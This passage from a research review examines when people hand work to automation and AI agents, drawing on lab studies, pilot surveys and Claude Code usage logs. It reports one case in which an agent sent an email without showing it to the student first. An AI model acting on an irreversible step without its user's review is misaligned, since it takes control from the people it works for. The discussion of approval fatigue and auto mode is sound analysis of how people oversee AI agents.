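The controller's choices fit this calculation. When ζ is 0.5, a second spent deciding counts as much as a second spent searching, and the controller never shows the images. It shows them only when ζ is 0.91 or 0.95, which makes a second of searching count about 10 or 19 times as much as a second of deciding. Even then, it shows them mostly to people whose estimated trust is very high, who might otherwise accept a wrong recommendation.

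When people's estimated workload was already high, it was more likely to stay high with the bare recommendation, which gave the least information, than with the danger bar. Akash and colleagues suggest that the bare recommendation left people unsure what to do. A rule that removes information whenever workload rises could therefore slow people down.

Akash and colleagues tested the controller on another 197 people. Fixed high transparency led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. All three versions of the controller fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The version with ζ at 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency.

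The controller lets a designer trade accuracy against speed, but these results do not show that estimating trust and workload improves the trade. A program that picked low or high transparency at random for each building would probably also produce accuracy and speed between those of the two fixed levels. A better test would check whether the controller leads to better decisions in the same time than a random program that shows each level as often as the controller does. The participants also had no other tasks, so the experiment could not show whether the controller protects people overloaded by other work.

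### Letting people ask for more information

Vogl and colleagues recommend explaining on demand, which avoids having to estimate operators' workload but relies on them to ask for information when it would help. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with their drone task, using an aid that was right 80% of the time.

In the first experiment, 73 students looked over each mission for six seconds, rated its difficulty, and then chose the more or less transparent display. In the second, 88 students started every mission with the less transparent display and could click to switch to the more transparent one. The extra information appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. Students also did missions without a choice of display.

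Students chose the more transparent display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Thirty-three of the 161 students never chose it, and 16 always did. In the first experiment, students chose it more often for missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others). They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus.

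Students were no better at telling good advice from bad when they could choose the display than when they had either display all the time. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the aid's good advice when they could choose, compared with 92% when the more transparent display was always on and 88% when it was always off. They also reported more workload after missions with a choice, although there were half as many of those missions. The second experiment found no clear increase in workload, perhaps because students could keep the default instead of deciding every time.

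The data can't establish whether the students asked for too little information. They asked more often when missions seemed hard, so comparing their accuracy with and without the extra information would make the information look less useful than it was. The experimenters could find out by sometimes giving the information to students who had not asked for it and withholding it from some who had.

Leaving the more transparent display on seems the safer default for this task. It did about as well as letting students choose, spared them the decision, and did better than the less transparent display in the group's pooled experiments. On-demand information may have an advantage when people would otherwise have to read everything. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier drone experiment in which people who could request information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had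 to step through all of it, with similar accuracy.

Operators with several tasks might ask for explanations less often than these students, who had only one. They would have to notice that they needed an explanation and then find time to request it. Overloaded people face the same difficulty when they set the level of automation themselves.

### When the system starts the handover

A system can reduce that difficulty by starting a handover itself and letting the person stop it. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe a prototype assistant called CODA that does this for routine jobs, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code. Keeping aircraft safely apart always remains the controller's job.

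CODA has three modes:

- In Manual mode, it monitors the situation and provides information, and the controller assigns the tasks.
- In Proactive-Light mode, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval.
- In Proactive-Strong mode, it announces that it will take over a task and goes ahead unless the controller vetoes this.

Three indicators determine the mode: traffic, task load, and the controller's mental state, which CODA estimates from physiological and behavioural signals. Each has a current level and a predicted level, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), which CODA combines into a score:

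S = w₁ × (current level) + w₂ × (predicted level),

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores decides whether CODA should do more or less. With equal weights, for example, low traffic now and high traffic in the forecast give a score of 2, so CODA could offer help before the rush begins. This addresses a problem in the example of the growing backlog, where setting up automation is easiest before there seems to be any need for it.

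CODA prevents constant switching by setting a higher threshold for moving up a mode than for moving back down, and by requiring the score to stay past a threshold for a minimum time. If Proactive-Light started at 2 and ended at 1.5, to use invented thresholds, a score drifting between 1.6 and 2.1 would cause one change of mode instead of several. CODA also cannot enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. This precaution is sensible because bodily signals are a poor indicator of overload, but a controller who needs the strongest help might not get it.

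CODA's explanations are short and tied to particular handovers. A notice identifies the flight or task, gives a reason such as high predicted traffic, and shows how to approve or cancel the change. The controller can request more detail. The reason is easy to produce because it only names the indicator that crossed its threshold, and the controller can check it against the traffic on the radar.

Veyrié and colleagues developed the design in three workshops that included eight expert controllers, all instructors. The controllers wanted to see mode changes about five minutes ahead. They preferred a simple fatigue alert to a continuous display of their mental state, and one warned, "You don't want to lose time by checking". They thought a five-second veto was much too short and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before CODA had started it.

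These comments are useful for design, but they come from a few people looking at prototypes. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure whether CODA reduced workload or improved performance in this study.

Other evidence suggests that a system can improve results by changing how independently it acts. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024), 50 people sorted deliveries in a simulated office with an AI-controlled robot. Some jobs needed both partners, because only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up their labels. Depending on its level of autonomy, the robot could ask what to do, propose an action and wait for confirmation, or change its action and tell the person.

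Teams scored highest when the robot adjusted its autonomy to the situation instead of keeping to one level. The aviators did poorly with forced handovers, but those could take a radio message away from someone halfway through entering it, whereas the robot mainly changed how it chose its own actions. The robot's rules also responded to the situation in the office and did not require an estimate of mental workload.

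The default when the operator doesn't respond may matter as much as who starts the handover. If a controller is too busy to respond, Proactive-Light leaves the task with them, while Proactive-Strong takes it away. Proactive-Strong can therefore help someone too overloaded to accept an offer, but it can also take a task from someone who would have refused but missed the notice. Busy people do miss notices, as some participants did in Brown and colleagues' firefighting study.

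A longer veto period gives the controller more chance to object, but it also delays the help. The right length depends on how much harm an unwanted handover would do. If CODA changes a transponder code a little earlier than the controller would have, the harm is probably slight. It could be greater if the controller was deliberately delaying an instruction so as to decide later which aircraft goes first. Veyrié and colleagues would leave such a task with the controller, even if it is normally routine. But CODA may have no way of detecting the plan, so the controller would still have to notice the message and veto the handover in time.

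## Surveys and observation of people using working systems

Most participants in the experiments had learned their task that day, and little depended on how well they did it. Airline pilots, plant operators and programmers work with the same automated systems for months or years and face the consequences of how they use them. If busy people are generally reluctant to hand over work, these workers should be reluctant too when they are busy.

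### What pilots and plant operators say

Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995), in *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*, surveyed 132 pilots of the Airbus A320, Boeing 747-400 and MD-11, then among the most automated airliners. The pilots liked and used their automation and generally wanted more of it. High workload was one of the situations in which they most wanted more, the opposite of growing more reluctant as workload rises.

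Even so, the pilots preferred systems that share the work to systems that act alone, and found automation obtrusive when it needed a lot of data entry or constant monitoring. Tenney and colleagues found it ironic that pilots want simple automation for the most complex part of their job, which is planning and managing several tasks when workload is high.

These answers concern the automation pilots would like to have. A pilot who wants more help may still leave the available automation off because it takes too long to set up. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a report on how pilots choose a level of automation for a descent. At the higher level, the flight computer calculates where to start descending and how to slow from 300 to 250 knots. At the lower level, it steers between waypoints, and the pilots take more responsibility for altitude and speed. According to the report, pilots need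 enough time to use the higher level. They may not have that time after a sudden runway change, when flight management systems can add to the workload, according to a review in the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck*.

O'Hara and Higgins report in their review for the nuclear regulator that busy operators sometimes leave automation off for the same reason. Operators may also want less automation for reasons unrelated to effort. They may have information the automation lacks, such as that a piece of equipment is about to return from maintenance, or they may want to keep up their manual skills.

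### Why operators' reasons and experimental results can differ

Operators' accounts seem to conflict with the early experiments in which people did not use automation more when tasks were harder. Both can be right, partly because asking people why they use automation is different from measuring how often they use it when they are busy.

An operator might have 20 busy periods and 20 quiet ones in a month, and switch the automation on in five of the busy periods and none of the quiet ones. She could truthfully say that she uses it because of high workload, even though she left it off in 15 of the 20 busy periods. A small experiment might miss this rise in use from 0% to 25%, especially if other participants switched their automation off when they became busy. Parasuraman and Riley warn that individual differences and interactions between causes make automation use hard to predict, so average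 use may stay the same even when people respond in opposite ways.

A task that an experimenter has made harder may also not feel much harder. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, traces the early findings to a small group of studies, including work by Riley, by Lee and Moray, and by Muir and Moray. Together, these studies suggested that people decide whether to use automation by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, and that task difficulty makes no difference.

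Patton then ran three experiments. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse with a lower or higher workload. The difference in workload did not change how much they used the automation, but it did not change their self-confidence either. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. In the third, participants' use of automation depended on how demanding they found the task and on changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence.

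For example, suppose an operator rates their trust in the automation at 7 out of 10 and their confidence in themselves at 6, a gap of 1. If a harder task lowers only their self-confidence, to 4, the gap grows to 3 and they have more reason to hand over control. If they also expect the automation to struggle and lower both ratings by 2, the gap stays at 1 and their choice may not change.

Trust alone is a poor predictor of how much people depend on automation. In Patton's review of earlier studies, the correlation between trust and dependence averaged only 0.13, so trust accounted for less than 2% of the variation in dependence. The small study of Army aviators found no link between trust ratings and use.

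Experience may explain more of the difference between pilots and laboratory participants. Patton cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people with seven hours of training changed the level of automation more often than newcomers, partly because switching took them less thought. An airline pilot may therefore adjust the automation to the workload when a novice would keep one setting. Pilots can also anticipate a busy approach and engage the autopilot ten minutes beforehand. They would do so because of the workload, but the autopilot would be on during both the quiet period and the busy one.

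### What people would hand to an AI agent

An AI agent can carry out several steps by itself, such as finding and booking a flight. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI about handing over such work (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person considered nine hypothetical tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

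Respondents chose "none" in 16.0% of cases, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%. They wanted the most automation for travel and communication and the least for mental health, where 31.8% of the answers were "none". The overall share of "the entire amount" answers is close to the 12.2% of trials in which the students in Milan chose full delegation, although the tasks and questions were quite different.

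This does not measure under-delegation, because Wheeler and colleagues did not say whether the AI would do the task better than the person. Some of the tasks, such as writing about one's feelings in a journal, also have little point if somebody else does them. People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, and for them doing the task is part of the benefit.

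People who rated their trust in the AI one point higher wanted about half a point more automation, with both measured on five-point scales. This link appears much stronger than the correlation of 0.13 in Patton's review, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Survey respondents answered both questions within minutes, with nothing to set up and no other work waiting, so trust may influence what people say they would hand over more than what they actually hand over.

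Participants who wanted a lot of automation could select reasons such as a task being mentally draining or automation keeping them organised in busy periods. Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many chose these reasons, so the survey does not settle whether busy people want more help.

The researchers conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. The written answers support this only in part. Of the 2,156 answers that could be classified, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task and 66.2% asked it to assist or work alongside the person; some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. Others may have taken that for granted, but it isn't possible to tell how many from their answers.

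### Regret after an agent has acted

*Assistant or Actor?* observed 20 computer science undergraduates doing five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email. None of the students had used it before. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
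| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check coursework before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without showing it to them first. The researchers call the feeling that an agent did a job competently but should not have done it without permission "delegation regret". One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review.

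The regret may not be entirely about permission, since the email also had the lowest rating for success. The researchers inferred regret from written comments rather than measuring it on a separate scale. They also suggest that people care more about whether an action can be undone than about how much is at stake, because students had little wish to be asked for approval when the agent checked their coursework. But in that task the agent only had to pick out the right file. The students could check its choice before submitting anything, so they had less to lose from letting it proceed.

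It is reasonable to want to see an email before it goes to a professor, and not a sign of under-delegation, because reading it takes a few seconds and it can't be taken back once sent. The same habit might be a poor use of time for someone with 200 minor actions to approve. The students had no competing work, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have given up the preview when busy.

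A separate screening survey of 64 students suggests that few want full control or none. Of the respondents, 42% were comfortable sharing control with the system and 33% wanted mostly manual control with occasional help. Only 6% preferred to delegate fully, and 5% wanted full manual control.

### When there is too much to check

People who keep the right to approve everything need time to do so. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine operator who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. In their design, the operator also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices, on which an AI system flags possible attacks and explains its reasoning faster than anyone can read it.

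Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. At one minute per alert, reading a day's alerts would take about 75 hours. The teams also reported that 83% of the alerts were false, so they had good reason to ignore some.

According to Conklin and colleagues, an overloaded operator may stop looking at the display (disuse) or may approve whatever the AI recommends (misuse). Knowing that someone is overloaded is therefore not enough to predict which will happen.

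Conklin and colleagues propose a system that estimates workload from what the submarine is doing, which avoids attaching sensors to the operator. Tracking more than 15 vessels, for example, counts as high workload. When workload is high, the AI handles more of the low-risk alerts itself and passes on only the most serious. It records every alert it handles, and the operator still has to review a sample of them. They present no new data to support the design, and they describe the link between these workload signals and how well people review alerts as a hypothesis.

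Garousi (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, makes a similar argument about software engineering. AI can produce code much faster than before, but engineers still have to choose between suggestions that all look plausible, and to read the code, correct it and fit it into the system. As the volume grows, this work can cancel out the time saved, much as checking limited the gains in Lijo's formula.

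Garousi mainly argues the case and does not measure how common the problem is. The evidence is seven blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, one academic paper, and experience from Garousi's own projects. Because Garousi chose sources that discuss these burdens, their agreement is weak evidence about engineers in general. The column suggests some useful things to record, such as how long people spend reviewing AI-generated work and how often they discard it.

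### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Some developers of coding agents publish records of how people use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. At the time, Claude Code required the user's approval before each action by default.

Experienced users approved fewer steps by hand. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with at least 750 used it in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. These trends are compatible because a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* quotes Anthropic's similar explanation that experienced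 users tend to intervene only when needed.

These figures don't show how much any individual changed. The data on approvals cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others from the start to let the agent run.

Anthropic also suggests that people give the agent less freedom than it could handle. The longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September and early January, and the growth was steady rather than jumping with each new model. In a passage in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compares these times with METR's estimate that AI models can complete tasks about five hours long.

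This comparison is the closest the logs come to evidence of under-delegation, but it is weak. As Anthropic points out, five hours is the time a person would need for the task. An agent ten times as fast as a person would finish it in 30 minutes, so a 45-minute run might already use the model's full ability. The typical run lasted about 45 seconds, perhaps because many users had only small jobs to hand over.

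### Approving almost everything

Manual approval may also achieve less than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Anthropic suspects that approving has become a habit, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove this. Suppose three of every 100 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those three and approve 97%. Someone who refused three requests at random would also approve 97%, but would let through nearly all the harmful ones. To tell these reviewers apart, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful requests people approved.

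Anthropic's comparison of manual review with "auto mode", which spares users from approving each action, is more informative. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. If those measures capture what matters to users, people who kept approving each step spent time on it without getting a better result, which would be a form of under-delegation.

The evidence on output is less convincing. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users proposed about 25% more code changes. But these users chose auto mode, and they may already have been more productive or had work that was easier to hand over. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the changes.

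Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans, which could help show whether users approved each step manually because they wanted control or because they never changed the setting. Users who do nothing now give up that control instead of keeping it. This resembles the experiment proposed earlier in which the automation is already running. If most new users leave auto mode on, the effort of changing the settings probably explains much of the earlier manual approval. Some might leave it on because they take a default as a recommendation, so Anthropic would also need to ask them why.

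None of these figures separates people who were busy or on a deadline from those who weren't. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which gives little data for comparing the same person on busy and quiet days. Researchers also can't tell from the logs what would have happened if the user had chosen differently. A programmer who interrupted the agent may have prevented a serious mistake or stopped work that was going well.

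### Agreement and conflict with the experiments

The rise in automatic approval with experience is consistent with the chatbot experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which using AI made people more likely to choose it again. People were randomly assigned to use AI, so the result can't be due to keener people choosing it in the first place. This makes it more plausible that practice also changes how programmers use coding agents, though the experiment involved a few minutes of small tasks rather than hundreds of sessions.

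The pilots' wishes about workload are consistent with the Army study, in which aviators accepted prompts when they reported more strain. Neither finding supports the idea that people generally become more reluctant to give up control as they get busier. The main exception is the nuclear operators who left automation off under high workload, and the work of switching it on may be enough to explain why they did.

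The field evidence is weakest on whether keeping control made the result worse. Pilots who flew a late runway change by hand may have chosen well, and researchers cannot tell from a survey or a log of switch settings how the approach would have gone with the computer flying. Laboratory experimenters can estimate the effect of keeping control by assigning the automation at random. Anthropic could similarly assign new users different default settings at random, then compare how long their work took, how many errors remained and how the differences changed before deadlines.
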